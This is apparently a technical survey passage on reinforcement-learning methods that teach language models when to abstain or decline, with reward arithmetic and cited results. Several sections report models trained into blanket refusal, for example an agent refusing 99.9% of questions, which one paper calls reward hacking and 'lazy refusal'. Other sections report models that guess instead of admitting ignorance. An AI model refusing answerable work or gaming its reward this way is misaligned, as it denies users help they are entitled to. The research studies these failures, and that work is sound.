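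With γ at 0.99, the multiplier on the absorbing reward is 99, so a learned reward of 0.02 adds about 2 to the value of ending. Kostrikov and colleagues added an input that marks the absorbing state and learned its value through ordinary training, because the closed formula on the right was less stable. They tested this correction on a task where a simulated arm had to reach a block quickly, using 600 human demonstrations. The always-positive reward failed completely without the correction, but with it the arm soon learned to imitate the demonstrations.

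The correction works less well when an episode can end in more than one way. All endings lead to the same absorbing state and receive the same learned reward, so a policy may get most of the return even if it ends the episode the wrong way. Jena and colleagues tested this in a grid world with four doors, where opening any door ended the episode but only the red one counted as success. Their version of Discriminator-Actor-Critic opened the red door in 26% of episodes, about the rate expected by chance. Finishing a task and refusing it also both end an episode, so if demonstrators do both, the correction can teach a policy that ending is worthwhile without teaching it which ending suits the case. Separate absorbing states for finishing and refusing might help, but Jena and colleagues did not try them.

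They instead used the reward log D − log(1 − D), which is positive for steps that look like the expert's and negative for other steps. Agents trained with it succeeded in 97% of episodes in the four-door task and in at least 91% in two other tasks with misleading exits.

*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) reports that this reward scored about 0 on Hopper and two other simulated walkers, on a scale where the expert scores 1. The always-positive reward matched the expert on all three. Kostrikov and colleagues had already suggested that the discriminator easily recognises the untrained agent's behaviour early in training, so most rewards are negative and the agent learns to end the episode. Wang's results in HalfCheetah and Reacher fit this explanation, because episodes there run for a fixed time and all eight reward formulas scored at least 0.88.

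### Paying for the decline

A more direct fix is to set the value of declining explicitly. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) add a stop token, ⊥, to a language model's vocabulary. Emitting it ends the response and earns a fixed reward r⊥, greater than 0 and at most 1, which represents the value of a fallback such as passing the problem to a person. A correct final answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and intermediate steps earn nothing.

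Let p be the probability of stopping at some point in a response, and C the average return from carrying on. The value at that point is

V = p · r⊥ + (1 − p) · C = C + p · (r⊥ − C).

This is linear in p, so the best p is 1 when C is below r⊥ and 0 when C is above it. The model should stop when the value of continuing falls below the reward for stopping. With a reward of 0.3 for stopping and no step rewards, the agent in the 20-step example would decline whenever its chance of success was below 30%, however many steps remained. But if the bonus of 0.1 per step were kept, even a run with no chance of success would be worth 2.0, and the reward for stopping would change nothing.

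C is hard to calculate because it depends on when the model would stop later. Davidov and colleagues instead use the value of the original model, which never stops early, and stop the response as soon as that value drops below r⊥. Without a KL penalty, this value is the probability that the finished answer will be correct, given the text so far.

A KL penalty causes a separate problem because the starting model gives the new token a probability of zero, so any use of the token would make the penalty infinite. Davidov and colleagues avoid this by calculating the penalty only over the ordinary tokens.

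#### What the proofs cover

The proofs assume that the value is known exactly. The rule then gets at least as much reward on average as never stopping, and strictly more if the model ever reaches a point whose value is below r⊥. The proof works backwards from the last token. At each point, the rule either stops for a reward larger than the value of continuing, or continues to points where it has already been shown to do at least as well as the original model. The rule also does at least as well as deciding from the question alone whether to stop.

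Declining as soon as the chance of success falls below the reward for declining does not always beat a single check later in the response. Suppose that reward is 0.3, a success earns 1, and the model's chance of success after 10 tokens is 25%. By token 100, a quarter of the responses have become certain to succeed and the rest certain to fail. The rule stops at token 10 and earns 0.3. Waiting until token 100 and declining only the responses certain to fail would earn 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.475 on average. Davidov and colleagues' guarantee comparing the rule with later checks therefore requires that responses which fall below the threshold do not recover before the check.

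They also prove that the rule is optimal among all policies that can use the stop token if there is no KL penalty and the original model already earns the highest possible reward. The second condition is demanding because such a model would correctly answer every question that has a correct answer within the length limit, leaving only the impossible questions to decline.

If no single token changes the chance of success by more than L, stopping partway through a response gains at most L over letting it finish. For example, if stopping earns a reward of 0.3, a model that stops when its chance of success has fallen to 0.28 gains only 0.02. Large gains in average reward require sudden drops in the chance of success, or questions where that chance is low from the start.

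#### What the experiments tested

Davidov and colleagues added a *probe* to two finished models rather than training a model to emit the stop token. The probe is a small network that reads the model's internal activations at each token and estimates the chance of a correct final answer. They trained it on completed responses, labelling every prefix with whether the final answer was correct. When the estimate falls below a threshold, the software halts the response. They set the threshold to produce a chosen rate of abstention on held-out problems, because the probe's estimates were not calibrated well enough to compare with r⊥ directly.

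The model Phi-3 correctly answered 16% of the competition mathematics problems in OlympiadBench when it never stopped. When the method withheld 90% of responses, 64% of the remaining answers were correct, compared with 34% for the best competing method. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy rose from 43% to 91%, compared with 75% for the best competing method.

This selectivity greatly reduces coverage. Out of 1,000 problems, Phi-3 would decline 900 and give about 64 correct answers instead of 160. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a decline is worth r⊥, the selective model scores higher only if 64 + 900 · r⊥ exceeds 160, so r⊥ must be above about 0.11. For Qwen, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 0.38.

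The probe shows that the models' activations contain usable information about coming failure, and a probe trained on grade-school problems worked almost as well on the competition problems. These results do not show that the policy can learn to act on this information. In the closest comparison, Davidov and colleagues fine-tuned the models to produce explicit "abstain" and "do not abstain" tokens, and this version often did little better than no abstention. But it decided at one fixed position and was trained on supervised examples rather than with a reward for stopping, so reinforcement learning with the stop token could turn out differently.

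### How length changes the credit

An episode that ends in a decline is usually short, which affects its weight in the training update. If every step has an advantage of 0.5, a 2-step refusal has a total weight of 1 and a 40-step run has a total weight of 20. If each total is divided by the episode's length, both episodes have a weight of 0.5.

Both versions are in use. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, compare them for a group of G attempts, where attempt i has T_i tokens and N is the total number of tokens. Writing φ for a single token's contribution, they are

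- sequence averaging, (1/G) · Σ_i (1/T_i) · Σ_t φ_{i,t}, the default in GRPO
- token averaging, (1/N) · Σ_i Σ_t φ_{i,t}, which DAPO and another variant, Dr. GRPO, use.

Engineers disagree about whether dividing by length removes bias or introduces it. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends the division so that each answer carries equal weight, whatever its length. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) treats it as a source of bias, because each token of a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty than each token of a short one.

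For declining, the token at which the attempts diverge matters most. In the travel agent example, one of the four attempts declines and has an advantage of +1.73, while the other three strand the traveller and have an advantage of −0.58 each. Suppose the decline takes 2 steps, the others take 40, and they diverge at the first step. Under token averaging, the pushes towards declining and away from cancelling are equally strong at that step, since 3 × 0.58 is about 1.73. But the long runs contribute about 20 times as much to the whole update as the decline does, mostly at later steps. Under sequence averaging, the totals are equal, but at the first step the push towards declining is 1.73/2, or about 0.87, while the push away from cancelling is 3 × 0.58/40, or about 0.04.

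Dividing by length therefore strongly reinforces a good decline and strongly punishes a bad one. If the seat had been free and the three long runs had succeeded, the lone refusal would have received −0.87 instead of 0.87. So sequence averaging should make a policy quicker both to adopt short refusals and to drop them, although this inference comes from the arithmetic of a single update, not from an experiment.

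Huang and colleagues' compromise averages over tokens separately for attempts with positive and negative advantages, then weights the two averages by the number of attempts in each group. In one setting, a small Qwen model finished training at 47.0% accuracy with this method, 44.8% with sequence averaging and 43.6% with token averaging. Which of the two standard methods did better depended on the model and the dataset. All the training problems were mathematical, and none called for a refusal.

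Long episodes also make it harder to tell which step caused a failure, since a late failure also penalizes the correct steps before it. *SimpleTIR* (2025) describes how this can make the policy collapse towards answering in one turn in agents that use tools over several turns. So training can shorten episodes even when it doesn't reward stopping early.

*ESPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem by having the software cut off reasoning that appears to have failed. Training then treats the cut as an absorbing failure state with its own reward, which concentrates the penalty near the suspected mistake. Accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 45.25% to 46.28%. Because the software makes the cut, the policy learns to avoid the mistake but gets no practice in choosing to stop.

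## Abstaining as a rewarded answer

A policy can learn to decline if "I don't know" is an available answer with its own reward. The usual rule gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer, where the penalty λ (lambda) is zero or more. In ordinary question answering, every answer ends the episode, so abstaining doesn't forfeit any later rewards.

### When an answer is worth the risk

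If the model's answer would be right with probability p, answering earns on average

p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−λ) = (1 + λ) · p − λ.

Abstaining earns 0, so the model should answer when

p > λ / (1 + λ).

With λ = 1 the threshold is 1/2, and with λ = 4 it is 4/5. An answer with a 70% chance of being right is worth 0.4 on average when λ = 1 and −0.5 when λ = 4. With λ = 0 the threshold is zero, so a guess is never worse than abstaining.

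This is the stop-token rule of Davidov and colleagues with the rewards rescaled. Adding λ to every reward and dividing by 1 + λ gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and λ/(1 + λ) for abstaining, so the reward for abstaining equals the threshold.

The rule is much older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, considered a recognition system that may reject an input instead of classifying it. If the penalty is 1 for an error and t for a rejection, the system should reject whenever its best guess has a probability below 1 − t. Setting t to 1/(1 + λ) gives the threshold above. Godin, Kumar and Mittal (2019), in *Learning When Not to Answer*, used the three-way reward to train a reinforcement learning agent that answers questions by following links in a knowledge graph.

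*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to benchmarks. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either an error or "I don't know", so a model that guesses outscores one that admits ignorance. Suppose two models both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. On the other 40, one abstains and the other guesses, getting 4 right. The guesser wins 64 to 60 under the usual scoring, but loses 60 to 28 if each error loses a point. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few hallucination tests will not help much while the main benchmarks still reward guessing, and that developers should change how those benchmarks are scored.

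They also proposed stating the penalty in the question. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) quotes a version of this prompt with the instruction to answer only if more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. Solving Chow's rule for the penalty gives this formula, so a threshold of 0.8 means a penalty of 4 points.

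Stating the penalty had little effect on models that had not trained with it. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) stated penalties of up to 100 points in prompts to 11 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. None of the 11 abstained on any of 1,273 medical questions. But on graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o abstained 20.8% of the time at the highest penalty, compared with 4.9% when the prompt mentioned no penalty.

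### How a group of samples assigns the credit

Suppose a model in GRPO training produces eight responses to one question, of which two are correct, four are wrong and two abstain. With λ = 1, the rewards add up to −2, so the mean is −0.25. An abstention earns 0, which is above the mean, so its advantage is positive. The table compares this with a right-or-wrong reward, which gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. The advantages in the table are divided by the standard deviation, as in GRPO.

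| Response | Number | Three-way reward | Advantage | Right-or-wrong reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 1 | +1.51 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Abstains | 2 | 0 | +0.30 | −1 | −0.58 |
| Wrong | 4 | −1 | −0.90 | −1 | −0.58 |

Training with the right-or-wrong reward discourages abstaining exactly as much as guessing wrong. This can lead the model to hardly ever abstain.

The three-way reward reproduces Chow's rule within each group. An abstention has a positive advantage when the group's mean reward is negative, which happens when the share of correct answers among the attempts is below λ/(1 + λ). Here the share is 2 out of 6. If four attempts were right and two wrong, abstaining would have a negative advantage at λ = 1 and a positive one at λ = 4. The model's other attempts show how hard the question is, so nobody has to label it as too hard.

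A few attempts give only a rough estimate of the model's chance of success, though. If the true chance is 60% and λ is 1, the model should answer. But about 18% of groups of six attempts will contain two or fewer correct answers, and those groups push the model towards abstaining.

### What a fixed penalty teaches

*TruthRL* uses this reward with λ = 1. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), who developed it, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets. These are the percentages for the Llama model on CRAG when it could also read retrieved documents:

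| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| Three-way reward | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |

Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, the three-way reward lowered the share of correct answers by 3.7 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 20.1 points. The abstentions were concentrated on hard questions. On a subset that almost no method answered correctly, the model trained with the three-way reward abstained on 84.5% and answered the rest wrongly, while the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward answered nearly all of them wrongly.

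Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining while keeping 1 and −1 for right and wrong answers. Answering then has the higher expected reward when 2p − 1 exceeds the reward for abstaining, so rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. As expected, the model abstained more as this reward rose, on 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of questions. They concluded that a reward of 0 is best. But their measure, the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, is the training reward with λ = 1, which favors that setting. If each abstention counted for half a point, the model trained with 0.5 would have scored 51.6 and the one trained with 0 would have scored 49.2.

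Mohamadi and colleagues tested a wider range of penalties by training a separate model for each. On logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie, Qwen3-1.7B gave wrong answers about 15% of the time at λ = 0 and less than 2% at λ = 1. At λ = 1, it abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones. At λ = 20, it abstained on everything.

The puzzle results may overstate how well the model recognised what it could not solve. Responses were limited to 4,096 tokens, and before training about 90% of those to hard puzzles reached the limit. The penalty for exceeding it was one and a half times the penalty for a wrong answer, while abstaining carried no penalty. In 59% of the 44 abstentions that Mohamadi and colleagues examined, the model gave a reason such as having taken too long. It probably learned, in part, when to give up on a long calculation.

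They also trained Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of the MATH benchmark. The first five columns of the table show the results in percent. The last column is calculated from them and shows what share of the answers that disappear as λ rises from the previous row had been correct.

| λ | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct share of answers withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.5 | 11.4 | 0.1 | – |
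| 1 | 50 | 87.6 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 14 |
| 2 | 67 | 85.8 | 6.1 | 8.2 | 90 |
| 5 | 83 | 81.8 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 83 |
| 10 | 91 | 62.9 | 2.8 | 34.4 | 88 |

The accuracy of the remaining answers is weak evidence of whether the model learned the right threshold, since even the model trained with λ = 0 is right 88.5% of the time. The withdrawn answers are better evidence, because a model that followed Chow's rule would withdraw only answers whose chance of being right lies between the old threshold and the new one. The steps to λ = 1, 5 and 10 fit this, though the step to 5 only just does. The step to λ = 2 does not, because the withdrawn answers should have been right 50% to 67% of the time and were not, but that step involved only about 2% of the questions. The check is rough, since each row is a separately trained model and the figures are net changes. Still, training with a fixed penalty seems to produce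 something close to the intended threshold.

### Adjusting the reward to the question

In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that a fixed reward for abstaining treats all questions as equally difficult. Their method calculates the standard GRPO advantages with λ = 1, then adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of each abstention, where p̂ is the share of correct answers among the group's attempts. In the group of eight, p̂ is 1/3, so the advantage of abstaining rises from 0.30 to 0.63. The added term ranges from 1 when every attempt fails to −1 when every attempt succeeds.

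This adjustment comes after the advantages are calculated because a higher reward for abstaining would raise the group's mean and so reduce the advantage of correct answers. Accuracy fell by 0.76 points when the reward was changed directly.

However, the three-way reward already accounts for difficulty through the group mean. With λ = 1, an abstention has a positive advantage exactly when p̂ is below one half, which is also when 1 − 2p̂ is positive. TIAR therefore leaves the threshold at 50% and strengthens the existing push toward or away from abstaining.

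The measured benefit is correspondingly small. Pan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on 656 questions from CRAG and tested them on AbstentionBench, which includes many questions with no good answer. They scored abstention by F1, which combines the share of unanswerable questions the model declined with the share of its abstentions that were justified. The Llama model beat TruthRL on 17 of 31 datasets, close to the half expected by chance. Each result comes from a single training run, and reducing the adjustment to 30% of its size made the model worse than no adjustment, so random variation between runs may be as large as the effect.

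*CalibraRL* (2026) makes a similar adjustment but accounts for the number of attempts. It starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, then calculates the probability that the true rate is below a threshold (50% by default) and raises the reward for abstaining as that probability rises. The probability is 75% after one wrong attempt and over 99% after six, so the reward for abstaining is higher after six, whereas TIAR adds the same amount in both cases.

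### One model, several thresholds

A model trained with one penalty has one threshold, but a doctor and a quiz player may want different thresholds. The obvious solution is to vary the penalty during training and state it in the prompt.

Wu and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct. For each training question, they drew a threshold t at random between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt and set the penalty at t/(1 − t). On competition mathematics, the trained model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold, and it abstained too much when t was 0. Mohamadi and colleagues had slightly more success on MATH. When they varied the penalty in the prompt from 0 to 10, one model's abstention rate rose by 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points across their separately trained models.

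A model that ignores the stated penalty can do fairly well. Mohamadi and colleagues drew the penalty, λ, from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 with equal probability, so a policy that ignores it is in effect trained with the average, 3.6. A model they trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6 did slightly better than the one that was given the varying penalty.

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found a further reason in how GRPO calculates advantages. Suppose six of eight responses are correct, two are wrong and none abstains. A wrong answer scores −1 at a confidence target of 50% and −9 at a target of 90%. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantage of a wrong answer is −1.5 at the 50% target and −7.5 at the 90% target. After the division it is −1.73 at both targets, and the advantage of a correct answer is +0.58 at both. The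 size of the penalty cancels out in the same way in any group with only two kinds of outcome, so it matters only when a group contains correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Such groups were rare in training and became rarer as it continued.

He and colleagues therefore stopped dividing by the standard deviation. The very large penalties at high targets then made training unstable, so they multiplied all rewards for a target p by (1 − p)^b. This does not change whether answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining, because it rescales every outcome for that target equally. They raised b from 0 to 1 during training, which gave high targets a strong influence early on and a weaker one later.

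He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 30,000 mathematical and factual questions and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the requested accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, abstention rose from about 19% to 49% and the accuracy of the remaining answers rose from about 68% to 81%. When they restored the division, the model again behaved almost identically at every target. This is good evidence that the division caused this uniformity in their setting. But the division cannot be the whole explanation, because Mohamadi and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, which already omits it, and still got only a weak response.

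The model's accuracy followed the order of the targets better than their values. On grade-school mathematics, it met every target. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of obscure factual questions, it fell short of the targets by an average of 38 percentage points, and a larger 30-billion-parameter model did little better. Without the option to abstain, the smaller model would have answered only about 5% of these questions correctly, so it should have abstained on nearly all of them.

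Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) got a more negative result in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* They trained Qwen3-14B on 504 trivia questions, each under confidence thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%, and tested it at 65% and 85%, which were not used in training. Raising the threshold from 65% to 85% reduced coverage by only 2.0 percentage points. When training used the same prompts but a fixed cost in the reward, coverage fell by 2.2 points, so varying the reward did not visibly improve the model's response to the threshold. On a smaller test set, the model still answered 24.5% of questions at a requested confidence of 95%, and about a quarter of those answers were wrong.

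The reward Terven and colleagues used may partly explain this. It gave 1 − τ for a correct answer and −τ for a wrong one, where τ is the threshold, so the two always differed by 1. When no response in a group abstained, the threshold therefore had no effect on the advantages, even without dividing by the standard deviation. He and colleagues get the same reward by fixing b at 1, and in their experiments it also produced a model that barely distinguished the targets. Terven and colleagues also trained on far fewer questions, and their results varied considerably between the three random seeds.

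Terven and colleagues got better results when they left the answering model unchanged and trained a separate copy as a selector, which estimated the probability that each proposed answer was correct. The software showed an answer only if that probability exceeded a threshold. On the smaller test set, raising the threshold from 60% to 95% reduced the share of questions answered from 45.7% to 1.3%. On the main trivia test, the selector released answers to 30.9% of questions, with an error rate of 14.5%. A filter based on the original model's own confidence released answers to 20.2%, with an error rate of 23.0%. On a different question set, though, the selector scored slightly worse than abstaining on every question would have.

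Wu and colleagues also moved the decision whether to abstain out of the model's answer. They had the model state a confidence c and gave it a reward of 2c − c² for a correct answer and −c² for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is p, the average reward is 2cp − c², which is highest when c equals p. Software can then compare c with any threshold. In both designs the model gives an estimate and a fixed rule decides whether to abstain, so a user can change the threshold without relying on the model to interpret it.

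### Refusal tokens

Supervised training can also teach a model to decline in a way that developers can adjust afterwards. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, began every reply in the training data with a special token, one for refusals and another for replies that comply. The model learns to predict which kind of reply it is about to give. After training, developers can have it refuse whenever the probability of the refusal token exceeds a chosen threshold. Separate tokens for different reasons to refuse let an operator adjust each kind of refusal independently.

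Another way to adjust the rate is to add a constant b to the token's score before the software converts scores into probabilities. This multiplies the odds of refusing by e^b. If the token has a probability of 20%, its odds are 1 to 4, and setting b to about 1.8 raises them to 6 to 4, a probability of 60%.

Supervised training matches the token's probability to how often declining is the labeled answer in similar training examples, so the probability reflects the model's own chance of error only if the labels do. If the probability equals the chance that an answer would be wrong, Chow's rule sets the threshold for declining at 1/(1 + λ), which is 50% for λ = 1 and 20% for λ = 4.

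One way to get such labels is to test the model before training. In their version of R-Tuning, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 responses to each training question and, if all were wrong, changed the target answer to "I don't know". These labels may go out of date as the model learns. When Wei and colleagues used them to adjust TruthRL's rewards, the average score over four question sets fell from 25.6 to 23.2.

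Abstention learned this way also spread to questions the model could answer. After R-Tuning on factual questions, the Llama model abstained on 91.3% of grade-school mathematics problems, although it had answered 83.0% of them correctly before this training. Fine-tuning on factual answers alone caused some of the lost accuracy, since a version trained without "I don't know" labels got only 16.3% right. The model trained with the three-way reward on the same factual questions abstained on 2.7% of the mathematics problems and got 84.6% right.

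## Why an abstain action can take over or disappear during training

Under a three-way reward, which scores correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions differently, a model gets the highest expected reward by abstaining when its answer would probably be wrong and answering otherwise. Training does not always produce this behavior. The model may stop abstaining altogether, which leaves no abstentions to reward, or it may abstain on nearly every question, including ones it can answer.

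### Abstentions that never get sampled

A model learns about abstaining from a group of attempts only if it abstains in some of them and not in others. At an abstention rate of 9.4%, about 55% of groups of eight include at least one abstention, but at a rate of 0.6% only 5% do.

Both rates come from *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026). They studied questions that lack essential information, such as a request for the value of x² + y that never defines y. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct responded "I don't know" to 9.4% of these, and in 0.6% of cases it also identified what was missing. To teach it both, they first fine-tuned it on 4,600 examples written by a larger model, then used reinforcement learning on a mixture with about 30% unanswerable questions. The reward on an unanswerable question was 0.3 for abstaining, plus another 0.7 for correctly explaining the problem. On an answerable question,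 it was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for abstaining. The table gives percentages on their test set.

| Training | Abstains on unanswerable | Also explains correctly | Abstains on answerable | Correct on answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 | 0.6 | 18.8 | 48.8 |
| Fine-tuning only | 51.9 | 37.0 | 17.3 | 55.4 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 65.1 | 8.5 | 12.5 | 53.3 |
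| Both | 68.1 | 55.1 | 20.4 | 57.2 |
| Both, without unanswerable questions | 4.4 | 3.1 | 0.5 | 67.5 |

Reinforcement learning alone was enough to teach abstaining, because the model already abstained often enough to be rewarded for it. It improved the explanations much less, because the model almost never produced them before it was fine-tuned on examples. The penalty for abstaining on answerable questions also mattered, since without it the model abstained on 36.2% of those questions as well as 82.4% of the unanswerable ones.

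These rewards depend on labels marking each question as answerable or unanswerable. On answerable questions, the model loses a point for abstaining but nothing for a wrong answer. It therefore learns to abstain when information is missing, but not when its own knowledge falls short.

In one experiment in *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on factual questions. At first they rewarded only correct answers, and the model then never abstained. They next switched to a reward that favoured abstaining whenever every attempt at a question failed. The abstention rate stayed at 0%, and 44.5% of the responses were wrong. The new reward had no effect on abstaining because the model no longer produced any abstentions to reward.

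Ordinary training for reasoning creates the same pressure. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that rewarding only outcomes discourages declining across the whole training distribution. It cites a benchmark of 20 datasets on which fine-tuning for reasoning made abstention 24% worse on average.

### Groups without a correct answer

On hard questions, many groups contain wrong answers and abstentions but no correct answers. Suppose six of eight attempts are wrong and two abstain. Because the group has only two kinds of outcome, the size of the gap between their rewards doesn't affect the advantages GRPO computes. Each abstention gets the same positive advantage whether it earns 1 point more than a wrong answer or 0.05 more, so every such group pushes the model towards abstaining.

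Gao and colleagues found that, among the groups that affect abstention, groups of this kind dominated early training. They call the result an "abstention trap". With the three-way reward at λ = 1 and a batch size of 64, Llama quickly reached 100% abstention. The rewards within each group were then identical, so learning stopped. Larger batches reduced the early loss of accuracy but did not prevent it.

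A very small reward can have the same effect. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, rewarding correct answers with 1 and wrong ones with 0. With no reward for refusing, the agent got 49.3% of questions right. When refusing for lack of evidence earned 0.05, it refused 99.9% of the time, even though answering had a higher expected reward whenever its chance of being right was above 5%.

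Zhang and colleagues describe this as reward hacking, but the agent that always refused earned only about a tenth of what it could have earned by answering. They also suggest a bias towards "lazy refusal", since refusing takes far less work than a multi-step search. Another probable factor is that the size of a reward cancels out within a group. An untrained search agent seldom succeeds, so many of its early groups would contain no correct answer, and in those groups a reward of 0.05 counts as much as a reward of 1.

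A warm start helps keep refusal from taking over by making correct answers more common. With a refusal reward of 0.2, a model first fine-tuned on 5,000 search transcripts from a stronger model refused 23.9% of the time, compared with 92.1% without the fine-tuning. But a warm start can leave too few refusals for training to reinforce. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded only correct outcomes and made 30% of the training questions unanswerable, the agent trained from scratch refused 52.2% of the test questions, while the warm-started agent refused 1.8%.

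#### Two ways to adjust the reward

Their own method, AWA-RL, starts by measuring p, the share of attempts in which an agent that never abstains gets a given training question right. The base reward for refusing is 1 − p^γ, where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. Answering earns p on average, so with γ = 1 the agent should answer when p is above 50%. With γ = 0.2, this threshold falls to about 25%. During training, the method also lowers the reward for refusing when a batch contains more refusals than expected, down to −1 if every response is a refusal. This reduction has to start early, because once all eight attempts in a group are refusals, they receive the same penalty and the agent learns nothing from that group.

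With γ = 0.2, the agent trained from scratch refused 24.6% of questions instead of nearly all of them. The warm-started agent refused 19.2%. Its accuracy over all questions fell from 55.2% when refusing earned nothing to 52.9%, but the share of its answers that were right rose from 55.9% to 66.2%.

KARL instead bases the reward on the attempts in the current group. If any attempt is correct, correct answers earn 1 and everything else earns −1. If none is correct, abstaining earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −1. To keep abstention from taking over early, KARL applies this reward to only half of the questions during the first half of training. The other half use a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so groups with only wrong answers and abstentions produce no update. The table shows the results, in percent, on NaturalQuestions, the set of factual questions used for training.

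| Model | Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 38.7 | 55.3 | 6.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3 | 43.7 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Three-way reward | 34.9 | 11.5 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | KARL | 42.7 | 16.7 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 23.0 | 44.5 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Right-or-wrong reward | 37.0 | 63.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Three-way reward | 11.9 | 5.1 | 83.0 |
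| Qwen2.5-7B | KARL | 26.3 | 24.2 | 49.5 |

KARL ranks first for both models on Gao and colleagues' reliability score, but that score penalises heavy abstention. On correct answers minus errors, KARL beats the three-way reward on Llama (26.0 against 23.4) but loses to it on Qwen (2.1 against 6.8).

KARL also applies a more lenient standard, counting a question as solvable if any attempt in a group is right. If each attempt has a 10% chance of being right, all eight attempts in a group fail only 43% of the time, so KARL counts the question as solvable in more than half of the groups. With groups of four, all attempts fail 66% of the time, and Llama's abstention rate rose to 56.8%. The method still needs enough hard questions. When Gao and colleagues trained Llama on questions it already got right about 90% of the time, it abstained on 0.5% of the test questions and got 51.0% wrong.

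### One gate for every question

Abstention can take over even without the division by the standard deviation. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that first chooses whether to answer and then, if so, writes the answer. The paper calls the first choice a gate.

Let p be the probability of answering and v = ln(p/(1 − p)) its log-odds, the number that the network computes. If an answer would be right with probability q, answering earns on average m = (1 + λ)q − λ, and the expected reward for the question is p · m. A small increase in v changes that reward at the rate p(1 − p) · m. The KL penalty on the gate, with strength β and starting log-odds v₀, changes at the rate β · p(1 − p) · (v − v₀). Subtracting one from the other gives the update:

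p(1 − p) · [m − β(v − v₀)].

The factor p(1 − p) multiplies both terms. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when p is 1%, and about 0.001 when p is 0.1%. As the model stops answering, the signal that could teach it to resume and the pull back towards the starting model weaken at the same rate.

That pull is weak. If the starting model answers 90% of questions, the KL divergence of a model that never answers is only ln(1/0.1), or about 2.3. With β at 0.01, the penalty is 0.023 points. The divergence in the other direction, from the starting model to the current one, would grow without limit and keep the model answering some questions, but standard training does not use it. Davidov and colleagues leave their stop token out of the penalty, so the token has no such pull.

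If each question had its own gate, none of this would be fatal. Each v would settle at v₀ + m/β, which is high for questions worth answering and low for the rest, as long as β is small. Che and colleagues show that collapse requires all of these conditions:

- Answering everything loses points on average, which means that the average chance of being right is below λ/(1 + λ).
- The questions share the parameters that set the gate, and the confidence signal feeding into it is bounded, so it can raise one question above another only by a limited amount until its weight grows.
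- Abstaining is a separate action, so the model can stop answering entirely.

Suppose λ is 4.5, which puts the threshold at 82%, and the model would be right 25% of the time on the hard questions, which make up four fifths of the total, and 95% of the time on the easy ones. Answering then earns an average of −3.13 on a hard question, 0.73 on an easy one, and −2.36 overall. If the model begins by treating all questions alike, the losses on hard questions outweigh the gains on easy ones, and training lowers the probability of answering everywhere. To keep answering the easy questions, the model would have to learn to tell them from the hard ones before it stops answering altogether.

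#### A reward curve that rises to zero

In this example, a model that answers 90% of all questions gets an average reward of −2.12 per question, compared with −0.24 at 10% and −0.02 at 1%. An engineer watching the average reward sees steady improvement only because the model is answering fewer questions. A model that answered only the easy questions would average 0.145, so a reward curve that levels off just below zero is a warning sign, especially if coverage is also falling.

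The shape of the curve follows from the update. When p is small, v falls at a rate of about 2.36p per unit of training time. p falls at p times that rate, or 2.36p², which gives p ≈ 1/(2.36t) after training time t. Che and colleagues prove a more careful version, in which the average loss shrinks roughly as 1/t.

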